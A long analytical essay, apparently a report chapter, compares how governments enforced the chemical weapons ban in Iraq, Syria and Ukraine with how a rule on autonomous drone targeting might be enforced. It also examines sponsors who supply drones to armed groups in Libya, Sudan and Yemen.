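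In March 1984 the United States publicly accused Iraq of using chemical weapons and restricted exports of several of their ingredients. In November it restored diplomatic relations with Iraq. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) reports that the United States later gave Iraq imagery and maps of Iranian troop movements, supply sites and air defences, although it knew Iraq was using gas. The intelligence helped Iraq plan some of its worst chemical attacks in 1988.

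The response was weak even though there was proof by 1984 that chemical weapons had been used. Specialists sent by the UN secretary-general had examined wounded soldiers and bombs in Iran, and laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland had identified mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. But the secretary-general's report did not say who had dropped the bombs. The Security Council said it was appalled and urged "both parties" to respect the law. It first named Iraq in a statement in March 1986, and none of its resolutions named Iraq up to the end of the war in 1988. Asadzade attributes the weak response mainly to Western governments' view of Iraq as a counterweight to revolutionary Iran.

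Iraq then used gas against towns, killing 130 people in Sardasht in June 1987 and about 5,000 in Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, in March 1988. Asadzade thinks the world's passivity probably emboldened Saddam Hussein. The timing fits both that view and a military explanation, because Iraq began using gas systematically when Iran was winning and used more of it after Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula in 1986. Gas also worked better for Iraq than it had for most armies. Ayatollah Khomeini cited Iran's inability to counter it when explaining why he had accepted a ceasefire.

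In June 1985, before diplomats had finished a treaty on chemical weapons, Australia brought together 15 countries and the European Commission to stop their companies from accidentally supplying chemical weapons programmes. This became the Australia Group. Members agree on a list of chemicals and equipment that need an export licence. They tell each other when they refuse a sale, and they consult the refusing member before approving a similar one. The group has no treaty and cannot punish anyone. It now has more than 40 members, but Russia and China have never joined.

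The controls came too late to stop Iraq. Van Anraat was still supplying thiodiglycol after the group first met. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes, but not of complicity in genocide, because the judges could not establish that he knew of Iraq's genocidal intent. Anyone accusing a software supplier under Article 16 would face a similar problem, because that case would also depend on what the supplier knew.

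The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans making, storing, transferring and using chemical weapons. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects military and industrial sites. The convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a suitable type and quantity. It therefore covers chlorine, which no government could ban outright.

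Price sees the convention as the response to Iraq's attacks. He argues that the weak reaction of the 1980s followed an older pattern, in which industrialised states avoided using gas on each other but quietly tolerated its use elsewhere, and that the convention then greatly expanded the taboo. The order of events supports him, but much else had changed. Treaty talks had begun before Iraq's attacks, and the end of the Cold War allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to agree in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 Western troops also faced Iraq's chemical arsenal themselves. The ban became stronger after Iraq had stopped being a useful friend, so the case does not show that tolerance alone does no lasting harm.

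### Syria: an ally with a veto

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria had built its chemical programme partly with imported chemicals. In 2014 the British government acknowledged that chemicals exported by British companies in the 1980s had probably ended up in Syrian nerve agents. Russia was the Syrian government's main arms supplier and later fought on its side, but nobody has shown that it supplied the sarin.

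The reaction was much stronger than it had been over Iraq. President Obama threatened air strikes, and Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Arms Control Today's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* recounts how the Security Council then imposed a plan, brokered by Washington and Moscow, that required Syria to join the convention, declare its stockpile and let others dispose of it. By mid-2014 Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price argued in Good Authority that the deal removed far more weapons than an attack would have.

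But Syria had kept some of its chemical weapons, and the OPCW could never confirm the Assad government's declaration. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the new government opened sites and archives after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and that in 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. The OPCW also verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions it had confirmed destroyed since 2014, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

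Reports of chlorine bombs began in 2014. Export controls could do little to stop them, because chlorine is widely used to treat water. In 2015 the Security Council set up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. Its *Letter dated 24 August 2016 from the Leadership Panel* (2016) assessed nine cases. In its reports that year, the Mechanism held the Syrian government responsible for at least three attacks and the Islamic State for one.

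Russia rejected the findings. In February 2017 it joined China in vetoing sanctions on Syria. That April an attack with sarin killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase. Price had no doubt that the Security Council's inaction had encouraged Assad to go on using chlorine. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed a proposal to extend the team's mandate. Two days later the team blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun as well. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November, and the team ceased to exist. Russia protected its ally without having to defend chemical weapons, by disputing the evidence each time and then blocking further investigation by the team.

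The OPCW's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The members can decide by a two-thirds majority when they cannot reach consensus. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later, with a mandate covering anyone "directly or indirectly involved" in an attack. The team cannot rule that a state has broken the convention, but its findings help the OPCW's members to do so. In 2021, after the team found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine, the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

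The team's fifth report, published by the OPCW (2026) in January, shows how much work it can take to investigate one attack. On 1 October 2016 a cylinder of chlorine fell near a hospital built into caves at Kafr Zeita and injured 35 people whom the team could name. The OPCW had kept the cylinder on its premises since April 2017. Investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and commissioned over 40,000 simulations of how the cylinder might have fallen. They tested the former government's suggestion that the attack was staged against traces of chlorine in the cylinder's rust, paint and brass valve. They concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder.

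The report also bears on the responsibility of sponsors. In its *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026), the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW pointed out that the report describes significant Russian air support for the Syrian operations at Kafr Zeita, in airspace that only Syrian and Russian forces controlled. It asked the OPCW to identify those who "enabled or supported" such attacks. The team's conclusion names the Syrian air force and the unit controlling the helicopter, but not Russia. Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia, and air support for an offensive does not prove that Russia knew about the chlorine. But the convention forbids members to assist in chemical warfare "in any way", and no OPCW body has yet applied that clause to a sponsor.

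### Russia's own use in Ukraine

Russia makes its own grenades and is a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so in Ukraine there is no sponsor that could withhold supplies. The remaining question is whether the other 192 members tolerate its conduct.

Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping tear gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of their shelters so that Russian troops can attack them with conventional weapons. Police may use tear gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. Ukraine's count rose from about 9,000 incidents in July 2025 to more than 12,500 in March 2026 and about 14,000 in November. Some of Ukraine's supporters repeat these figures, including the German diplomat Korczynski, who gave 12,500 as the current number in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026). Repeating the count does not independently confirm it, and in most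 cases Ukraine's own records do not specify the type of munition.

In May 2024 the OPCW called the two sides' accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated" and noted that neither had formally asked it to investigate, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog* (2024). Ukraine then asked for help. The OPCW (2024) reports that its staff investigated a grenade that had fallen into a trench near the village of Illinka on 20 September. They interviewed witnesses, checked the dates and locations recorded in photographs and videos, and traced who had handled the samples. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it.

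In February and June 2025, the OPCW published reports on further visits. In the February report, the OPCW (2025) said that every grenade collected contained CS or its breakdown products. The visits covered only seven grenades, a tiny fraction of Ukraine's count, and did not establish who had used them. In *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, Rozei (2025) quotes OPCW staff as saying that their task "was never to look at where the grenades came from". Russia said the report contained "discrepancies" and questioned whether the samples had been kept secure.

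Ukraine therefore traced the user itself. Its investigators linked the Illinka grenade to the Russian military partly through a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, and in November 2026 Ukraine sent their report to all the convention's members. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as the first to make that connection. Ukrainian prosecutors also named a Russian colonel as a suspect. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its technical standards, but this is not a finding of Russian guilt. According to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026), Russia's envoy claimed that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel.

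The use of chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, is much harder to prove because it evaporates and breaks down quickly in the open. The United States accused Russia of using it in May 2024, and Ukraine reports that its own laboratories have found residues. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that they could confirm its use, but the OPCW has not done so. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) adds that using tear gas and chloropicrin had become standard practice among Russian troops and that Russian commanders supported this. The agencies did not publish their evidence, so outsiders must decide how far to trust these conclusions.

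Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of the same offence. In July 2026 it told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin that January and April, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). It did not argue that armies should be free to use the gas. Ukraine has also shown a grenade with part of its factory marking erased, which it treats as a sign that Russia knows the weapon is illegal. That is plausible, although the marking might also have been erased to protect the factory from sanctions.

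Other governments have responded, but have achieved little. OPCW members refused Russia a seat on the organisation's executive council two years running, according to a 2025 submission by the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW. The BBC's *UK sanctions Russian troops over chemical weapons use in Ukraine* reports that Britain also imposed sanctions on two defence ministry centres. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible. In 2024, 59 countries had backed a joint statement on the subject. The two statements had different kinds of signatories, so the lower number may not mean weaker support. Most OPCW members signed neither, and Ukraine's count of incidents kept rising.

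### Price's reading and the doubts about it

In 2017 Price predicted that the violations in Syria were unlikely to lead to routine use of chemical weapons in future conflicts. If the Dutch and German agencies are right, that forecast has failed for tear gas and chloropicrin. It has done better for nerve agents, which nobody has credibly reported on the battlefield in Ukraine. Price could also note that Russia, like Syria, denies the attacks instead of defending them. But Russian soldiers can apparently use gas thousands of times while their diplomats endorse the ban, which suggests that the norm still shapes what governments say in The Hague but does little to protect soldiers.

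*Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, an E-International Relations article by Brett Edwards and Mattia Cacciatori, anticipated part of this problem. They doubted that the outcry over Syria had strengthened the norm, because diplomats were ignoring cases at its edge. Their main example was incapacitating agents like the gas that Russian forces used to end the Moscow theatre siege in 2002, which killed at least 125 hostages. They also mentioned the tear gas that police use legally, which turned out to be the norm's weaker point in Ukraine. They argued that a taboo's success can even weaken it, because once people stop discussing why a weapon is wrong, they become worse at arguing about cases that don't clearly fit.

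A prohibition on autonomous targeting would have a similar boundary problem. Terminal guidance would remain legal under most proposals, as tear gas is for police, and soldiers would carry drones that could also target autonomously after a software change. Negotiators would have to address this when drafting the rule.

Michelle Bentley raises a different objection in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2016). She argues that governments use the taboo to advance their own policies, and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. American policy on Iraq supports her first claim. The United States helped Iraq while Iraq was using gas, then cited the same attacks in 2003 as part of its case for invading. A government can only gain from invoking a taboo if others respect it, so this strategic use does not prove that the norm is empty. But a government's outrage at an enemy's gas attacks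 is poor evidence of how it would treat a friend's.

Bentley's claim that the taboo made things worse in Syria is harder to assess. Price had argued in 2013 that no country was considering intervention before the chemical attacks, even though conventional weapons had already killed about 100,000 people. If he was right, the focus on gas did not divert help that would otherwise have come. Bentley could reply that the threat of strikes and the bargaining over them changed the war. Neither can show what would have happened if governments had treated Ghouta as one massacre among many.

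The three cases suggest that alliances are a better predictor than the rule of how governments react to chemical weapons use. Western governments were lenient with Iraq when it was useful to them and severe with Syria and Russia, which were not. Russia shielded Syria for the same reason the West had been lenient with Iraq. Governments would show the same partiality in enforcing a ban on autonomous targeting, so the ban would need procedures that work even when the violator has powerful allies.

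### What a rule on autonomous targeting could borrow

The 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited Iraq's use of chemical weapons, so even a weak investigation could record a violation, and diplomats could later build on a rule that nobody had disowned. No such rule covers autonomous targeting. If governments now stay quiet while an ally's drones choose which soldiers to kill, there is no violation to record, and the practice may become the standard. Tolerating a practice before a rule exists is therefore probably more dangerous than tolerating a breach of an existing rule.

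The tools that helped the chemical ban to recover would carry over unevenly.

| Tool | Its use against chemical weapons | Could a rule on autonomous targeting have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical samples | Grenades, soil and a cylinder kept traces of the agent | Partly: wreckage survives, but users can erase or change software |
| Independent laboratories | Two laboratories tested samples separately | Yes, to test what a captured drone can do |
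| Inspectorate | Inspectors checked factories and destroyed stocks | Only for investigations; targeting software needs no special factory |
| Power to name the user | OPCW members created it by majority vote | Not in the CCW while every member has a veto |
| Supplier controls | Exporters licensed ingredients before the treaty existed | Yes for drones and some parts, weakly for software |

Laboratories could help investigate autonomous targeting. The chair of the expert group said on record that what matters is what a system can do, and engineers could try to establish this from a captured drone, much as chemists establish what is in a grenade. They would need an intact memory chip and perhaps the maker's help. Turkey's refusal to share source code suggests they would not always get that help. Even a successful test would show only that the drone could choose a target, not that it did so in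 a particular attack.

An inspectorate for software could not copy the OPCW's factory visits. Even with those visits, Syria hid rockets and bombs from inspectors for more than a decade. The methods used at Illinka would transfer better, because investigators can interview witnesses, check video files and trace who handled the evidence whatever the weapon. A small permanent team with these skills would cost little compared with a full inspectorate. From the start, it should have the power to name who used a weapon. The OPCW's members had to fight for that power after the attacks in Syria, and its staff still did not have it when they tested the grenades from Ukraine.

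Whether states could create such a team depends on how they make decisions. Russia ended the joint UN and OPCW team with a veto, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention replaced it by a vote that Russia lost. Every CCW member has a veto, so a powerful supplier could block an investigation of its ally as Russia did. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could adopt majority voting, but the states whose weapons most need investigating would probably not join. A protocol within the CCW could require consensus to change the rules while letting a fixed number of members start an investigation.

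Supplier countries can control exports without a treaty. The Australia Group first met about a year after UN specialists confirmed Iraq's use of gas, and eight years before the convention opened for signature. Governments that export armed drones could also start by agreeing on which autonomous functions need a licence and telling each other when they refuse one. The group's founders had an advantage, however, because Western companies sold Iraq much of what it needed. Today China makes many of the small motors, cameras and batteries in the drones on both sides in Ukraine, and a group without China could not control those parts. Cameras and processors, like chlorine and unlike the mustard gas precursor thiodiglycol, are also too common for licensing to stop their spread. The controls would work best on complete drones, specialised guidance modules and military training data, which fewer suppliers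 can provide.

The chemical ban also benefited from the limits of gas as a weapon, which no institution could reproduce. Gas cannot destroy tanks, the wind can blow it back, and masks protect soldiers from it, so most armies could give it up without expecting to lose a war. Iraq's success against poorly protected Iranian troops was an exception. Armies expect far more from drones that can find targets despite jamming, and a government whose ally was winning with them would have a stronger reason to tolerate their use than Western governments had to tolerate Iraq's use of gas in 1988.

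## Armed groups with state sponsors: does delegation change how drones are used?

Iraq, Syria and Russia had all accepted bans on using chemical weapons, so other governments could at least accuse them of breaking their word. Armed groups cannot join most weapons treaties, so outside pressure on them comes mainly from the states that pay and arm them. Political scientists have tested whether sponsors restrain the groups they support, but they have measured killings of civilians, not drone use.

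### What sponsorship does to violence against civilians

In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) combined new data on foreign support for rebel groups with data on one-sided violence, meaning the deliberate killing of civilians by an organised force. They start from the premise that a group that lives off the local population has a reason to treat it well, and that foreign funding removes that reason.

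Some sponsors give armed groups another reason for restraint. Salehyan and his co-authors treat the sponsor as an employer whose agent has its own aims and knows more about events in the field. They expected democracies and states with strong human rights lobbies to care more about atrocities and therefore restrain the groups they support. They also expected a group with several sponsors to behave worse, because no single sponsor can restrain it. Their clearest finding was that a sponsor's characteristics influence how the group behaves. Wood's *Arming the Opposition* brought the study into the 2014 American debate over whether to arm Syria's moderate rebels.

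Later evidence mostly supports the idea that control depends on the sponsor's effort. In data for 1989 to 2017, rebels who received help from other armed groups killed more civilians. Unless Washington chose its partners carefully and punished breaches, American-backed militias in Somalia and Syria sometimes used the resources it gave them to attack local rivals against its wishes. But Reyko Huang and Patricia Sullivan found in 2021 that rebels with foreign money, weapons or training were more likely to provide schooling and health care. That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that sponsored rebels stop caring about civilians, although a group can provide health care in one district and massacre people in another.

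PRIO's *Governments Don’t Outsource Atrocities to Militias. Here’s What Really Happens* rejects the idea that governments use militias to do what they would be ashamed to do themselves, though it notes that atrocities are more common in civil wars that involve pro-government militias. Because it concerns governments and their own militias, its conclusion may not apply to foreign sponsors, which can deny their role more easily.

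A weakness of these studies is that sponsors choose their clients. A state that wants a rival destroyed may pick a group that would have been brutal without its money. The data also count deliberate killings, so if a drone's software mistook farmers for fighters, their deaths might not be recorded as one-sided violence. The research therefore gives some reason to expect little restraint from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Iran, neither of which is a democracy, but it does not directly cover autonomous weapons.

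### Libya: what the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

In 2019 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised government. Turkey sent that government drones, air defences and military advisers, and in 2020 Haftar's forces retreated. The government and allied militias that used the Turkish weapons were not rebels, but they depended on a foreign sponsor as heavily as many rebel groups do.

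In March 2021, a UN panel of experts described the retreat. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a passage in which the panel said convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small drone that circles before diving onto a target. The panel said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to whoever had launched them, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

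The campaign group Stop Killer Robots took the passage as proof, and its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* states that someone had used autonomous weapons there. The panel's wording is less definite. Because of the "or", every attack on the retreating fighters could have come from ordinary remotely piloted drones. "Remotely engaged" also suggests that a person was controlling the weapon. And "programmed to attack" describes what the weapon could do, not how its crew used it on a given day.

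Flying without a data link does not show that the drone searched for its own targets either, because a drone with terminal guidance can also finish an attack without one. The word "find" suggests that it did, but the panel published no flight records, video or operator's account that would confirm it.

STM, which makes the Kargu-2, has described the drone both as autonomous and as dependent on an operator. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, crews can operate it manually or autonomously, and The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cites STM as saying that it uses machine learning to select and engage targets. After the panel's report became news, STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. The company had an interest in both claims, because advertising autonomy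 could help sales and denying it could protect the company's reputation.

The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) stresses this and reads the passage as reporting only a "possible use" of such weapons. It is a reasonable guess that some of the attacks on convoys were fatal, but nobody has publicly tied a death to a drone operating autonomously.

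Even if a Kargu-2 did choose its own targets, the people it attacked were fighters, and a retreating fighter who has not surrendered is a lawful target. The rule at issue for Turkey was the UN arms embargo on Libya, and Turkey responded that it was helping a recognised government under a security agreement. No government had to explain the software or decide whether it was acceptable, and neither did anyone else.

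### Sudan: supply routes to the Rapid Support Forces

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of the militias of the Darfur war, have fought Sudan's army since April 2023. They had no air force of their own. *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that by 2026 both sides were striking far behind the front, and that a UN fact-finding mission counted more than 1,000 people killed in drone strikes in the first five months of the year.

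The mission's chair told the Human Rights Council in September that a network had moved weapons and drones by air, land and sea to Nyala, the RSF's main base in Darfur (UN Geneva's *HRC63* (2026) carries his statement). It linked people and companies in the UAE, Chad, south-eastern Libya and Puntland, a region of Somalia. Several findings fill in parts of the route:

- A UN panel on Libya found that a battalion under Haftar's command passed fighters and weapons to the RSF from the desert town of Kufra, and gave them a rear base 75 kilometres to its southwest, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.
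- A draft UN report summarised by the Council on Foreign Relations describes three Boeing 727s, linked to an American military contractor's business network, that carried mercenaries, weapons and drones for the RSF. A partner in the business denies any connection.
- The fact-finding mission itself reported that equipment in RSF areas matched systems that other countries had earlier exported to the UAE, some of them Chinese-made, according to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026).

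Amnesty International had reached a similar conclusion in May 2025, when it identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in RSF hands and traced the howitzers to the UAE, the only known importer. If that is right, the UAE retransferred weapons that China had sold to it, and China lost control of them.

The accusations have moved closer to the Emirati state over time. In January 2024 the UN's experts on Darfur called reports of Emirati arms flights through Chad credible. Ciric's *UAE says UN report clears it of Sudan war allegations* (2025), published in an Emirati newspaper, reports the UAE ambassador's response to the experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025). He said it did not make "a single finding against the UAE". The fact-finding mission of September 2026 was harsher but still careful. McNeil's *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan* (2026)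 quotes its finding that "individuals and entities operating from, registered in, or linked to" the UAE played a significant role. That wording covers companies registered in the UAE whether or not the government directed them.

Much of the new evidence concerns people rather than hardware. The mission counted up to 2,000 Colombian contractors who helped run the RSF's drones and other advanced weapons. *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea, 2026), a Human Rights Watch investigation, traced hundreds of them to an Abu Dhabi company, Global Security Services Group. It also reported that contractors were in El Fasher when the RSF captured the city in October 2025 and killed and raped on a large scale. A confidential UN report delivered in early November 2026 describes a similar company with links to the ruling family, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). The headline of WardheerNews' *Leaked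 UN report 'establishes conclusively' that UAE hired Colombian mercenaries* (2026) attributes the hiring to the state itself.

Human Rights Watch closed part of that gap in December, when it reported that Emirati authorities had trained the Colombians and given them instructions. It said other governments should investigate Emirati officials for complicity (allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) carries the release). Instructions matter legally because the International Court of Justice's control test depends on them, but an accuser would still have to connect them to particular attacks. The court has not examined these allegations. Sudan sued the UAE there for complicity in genocide, but in May 2025 the judges dropped the case because the UAE had never accepted their jurisdiction over such disputes.

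The UAE denies arming the RSF, and issued a long denial in response to the November report, according to PassBlue's *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War* (2026). The UN embargo covers only Darfur, and in September 2026 the UAE publicly urged the Security Council to extend it to the whole country, according to Massoud's *UAE urges UN Security Council to expand Sudan arms embargo nationwide* (2026). A wider embargo would mainly restrict the Sudanese army, the RSF's enemy, so the proposal posed little risk to the UAE. In October the Council renewed the embargo without extending it beyond Darfur. China and Russia wanted to keep it limited to that region, according to Massoud's *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur* (2026).

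The UAE denies sending arms to the RSF rather than defending the transfers, which gives Price's argument some support, but the supplies continued while it denied them. States that criticise the UAE also face questions about their standing to do so. When Britain called for publication of the experts' report, an adviser to Sudan's army-led government asked how that fitted with Britain continuing to license exports of military equipment to the UAE, according to an October dispatch on allAfrica.

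The Colombian contractors are the best evidence against autonomous targeting. The United Nations summary of the mission's findings describes them as directly involved in operating combat drones, and a force that needs foreign crews to fly its drones is using remote control. The RSF's repeated strikes on fuel and power sites in El Obeid between May and July 2026 would not even require remote control, because a fuel depot does not move and someone can enter its coordinates before launch. Both sides have attacked civilian sites with drones, but no investigator has publicly established that a drone in Sudan chose its own target.

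The Sudanese army's record also makes it hard to blame delegation for how the RSF uses drones. The army is a government force, but it too relies on foreign drones, including loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. The UN fact-finding mission blamed it for strikes that killed at least 70 people at a hospital in Ad-Da'ein. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National led with the army's conduct in *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones* (2026). JURIST's *UN Fact-Finding Mission warns foreign support is fueling Sudan’s war* (2026) reports that the mission found violations by both the army and the RSF. In Sudan, sponsorship seems to have determined who could fight with long-range drones more than how carefully they used them.

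### Yemen: Iranian weapons and preset coordinates

The Houthis, an armed movement that has held Yemen's capital since 2014, have had Iran as their main sponsor for most of their war. The Security Council banned arms transfers to them in 2015. In January 2018 the UN's experts on Yemen concluded that Iran had failed to take the measures needed to prevent such transfers. Their evidence included the Houthis' Qasef-1 drone, which closely matched an Iranian model, the Ababil-T.

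In July 2025, forces allied with Yemen's recognised government said they had intercepted about 750 tonnes of weapons bound for the Houthis. According to US Central Command, the cargo included cruise, anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, hundreds of drone engines, and manuals in Farsi. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation that Iran had sent the weapons baseless. Iran usually says that it supports the Houthis politically and that they build their own weapons.

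The claim about building is partly true. The Houthis assemble many of their drones in Yemen, using engines and electronics that anyone can buy from commercial suppliers in China and elsewhere. But Iran's denial was weakened in May 2024, when Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, reported as an achievement that technology for an Iranian anti-ship missile had reached the Houthis.

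Most Houthi drones do not select their own targets. The long-range models, relatives of the Iranian-designed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine, fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch. Ships are harder to hit this way because they move. When the Houthis sank the cargo ships *Magic Seas* and *Eternity C* in July 2025, they used explosive boats and gunmen in small craft. People chose the ship in both attacks, sometimes because its company had sent vessels to Israeli ports.

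One Iranian missile in Yemen, the "358", comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The US Navy seized examples from smugglers' boats in late 2019 and early 2020. American officials thought that a crew launches it into an area, where it flies in a figure of eight until its sensors detect an aircraft or its fuel runs out. If they are right, the missile selects its own target within an area the crew has chosen.

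The 358 has drawn almost none of the outrage that the Kargu-2 did, although the 358's target selection is better documented. It was built to attack aircraft, and most proposals would restrict such a weapon without banning it. But helicopters carry people, and a missile circling in busy airspace may not distinguish civilian aircraft from military ones. Limits on area and duration were meant to cover weapons like the 358, but Iran has given the missile to a group that no government can inspect.

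### What the sponsors and makers say

The table covers the three accused sponsors, and China as a maker. The vote is the 2023 vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on the first resolution on autonomous weapons.

| State | Position on autonomous weapons | UN vote, 2023 | What it supplied, or allegedly supplied | What it admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Human control need not be constant in every phase | Abstained | Kargu-2 and larger armed drones to Libya's recognised government | Military help under a security agreement; STM says an operator must approve an attack |
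| UAE | Belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has called for a binding treaty | Abstained | Weapons, drones and Colombian crews to the RSF (alleged) | Nothing; denies arming the RSF |
| Iran | Also belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement | Abstained | Missiles, drones and parts to the Houthis | Political support; denies sending arms |
| China | Would ban only a narrow class of weapons that people cannot stop or control | Abstained | Drones and bombs to the UAE, some of which allegedly reached the RSF | No responsibility for any retransfer |

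None of the four was among the five states that voted no in October 2026. They were cautious at the UN and promised very little on autonomous weapons, so it is difficult to call them hypocrites. For the same reason, the theory of evasion fits the arms embargoes much better than it fits human control. The embargoes are binding law, and states can get around them by routing arms through private companies and third countries. Apart from the embargo that already covered the 358 missile, no rule forbade sending its search function to Yemen, so no sponsor needed a loophole to do it.

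### Why proof fails

An investigator who wants to hold a sponsor responsible for autonomous targeting has to show that the sponsor supplied the weapon and that a machine chose the target. These cases show how an investigator can fail to prove either point.

The experts can usually identify where a weapon was made, because serial numbers and components survive an explosion, but they have much more trouble showing who passed it on. The Chinese bombs in Sudan were sold to a legal buyer before they reached an illegal user. The aircraft belonged to companies, and the Houthis' engines came from shops that also sell to hobbyists. Investigators also have to meet a standard of proof, often "reasonable grounds to believe", which is enough for a UN mission but lower than a criminal court requires. A sponsor can exploit every step between the factory and the front, as the UAE did when it treated the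 lack of a finding against it in the 2025 report as an acquittal.

The software and flight log that could show how a target was chosen usually burn with the drone, and the user holds any remaining copies. Because the Kargu-2 also has a manual mode, even a laboratory test of an intact one would not show which mode the crew selected. Armed groups seldom keep records of each attack and almost never publish them. Even the operators may not know how much of the targeting was automated.

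The two gaps reinforce each other. A sponsor that denies sending the drone cannot be asked how it configured the targeting, and the group that fired it can answer questions about targeting only by admitting where it got the drone. Even if the supply is proved, the sponsor can still say that the group changed the settings. In Libya, Turkey barely disputed that it was helping, but settling the question of supply did not by itself answer the questions about targeting.

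Colombian contractors may have helped investigators more than any wreckage did, because they had families, phones, bank accounts and recruiters. PassBlue's account begins with a call that a retired corporal's family received from the company that had hired him. Software that searched for targets by itself would leave no such trail. A sponsor worried about exposure would therefore have a reason to replace crews with software, apart from any military advantage.

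### Whether armed groups would gain from autonomy

Most armed groups arguably do not need autonomous targeting. Remotely piloted drones are cheap, and a volunteer can learn to fly a small one in weeks. Preset coordinates are enough to strike power stations, markets, airports and camps, where much of the harm in Sudan has occurred. Target recognition needs training data and engineers, and it fails in ways a militia may be unable to diagnose. It helps most where jamming is heavy, but many armed groups face opponents who jam little or badly. A group that aims to terrorise a population has even less use for a weapon that distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

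This reply fits the record so far. It is weaker as a forecast, because the sponsor would do the engineering and the group would only have to press a button. The RSF's network flew in up to 2,000 foreigners to help run advanced weapons, which suggests that skilled crews were scarce, and autonomy reduces the need for them. Sponsors may also want to test new weapons without risking their own soldiers or reputation. *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026) already applies that idea to Sudan, though the warring parties have demonstrably tried out long-range flight and foreign crews there, not weapons that choose their own targets.

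The best evidence for overturning the reply would be a captured drone whose intact memory recorded a search, a match and an attack with no operator's command in between. Repeated hits on moving vehicles or people where jamming or distance ruled out a radio link would be almost as good, provided investigators could also rule out a fibre-optic cable and an earlier lock by a pilot. Testimony from crews about what they saw on their screens would help, as would a sponsor's training manual. If a group's strikes on moving targets kept rising while its number of operators fell, that would at least justify a closer look.

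## Autonomous targeting in the war in Ukraine

The evidence that machines have chosen whom to attack in Ukraine is limited, though stronger than in Libya, Sudan or Yemen, where no investigator has shown that this happened. One company head has described a test on Russian soldiers, and Ukrainian experts have examined Russian drones that struck a city. Almost everything else that people call autonomous in this war is navigation or terminal guidance, with a person still picking the target.

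Inconsistent vocabulary makes claims about autonomous weapons in Ukraine hard to compare. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found that Ukraine had no official definition of an autonomous weapon and that Ukrainians often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

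### Terminal guidance

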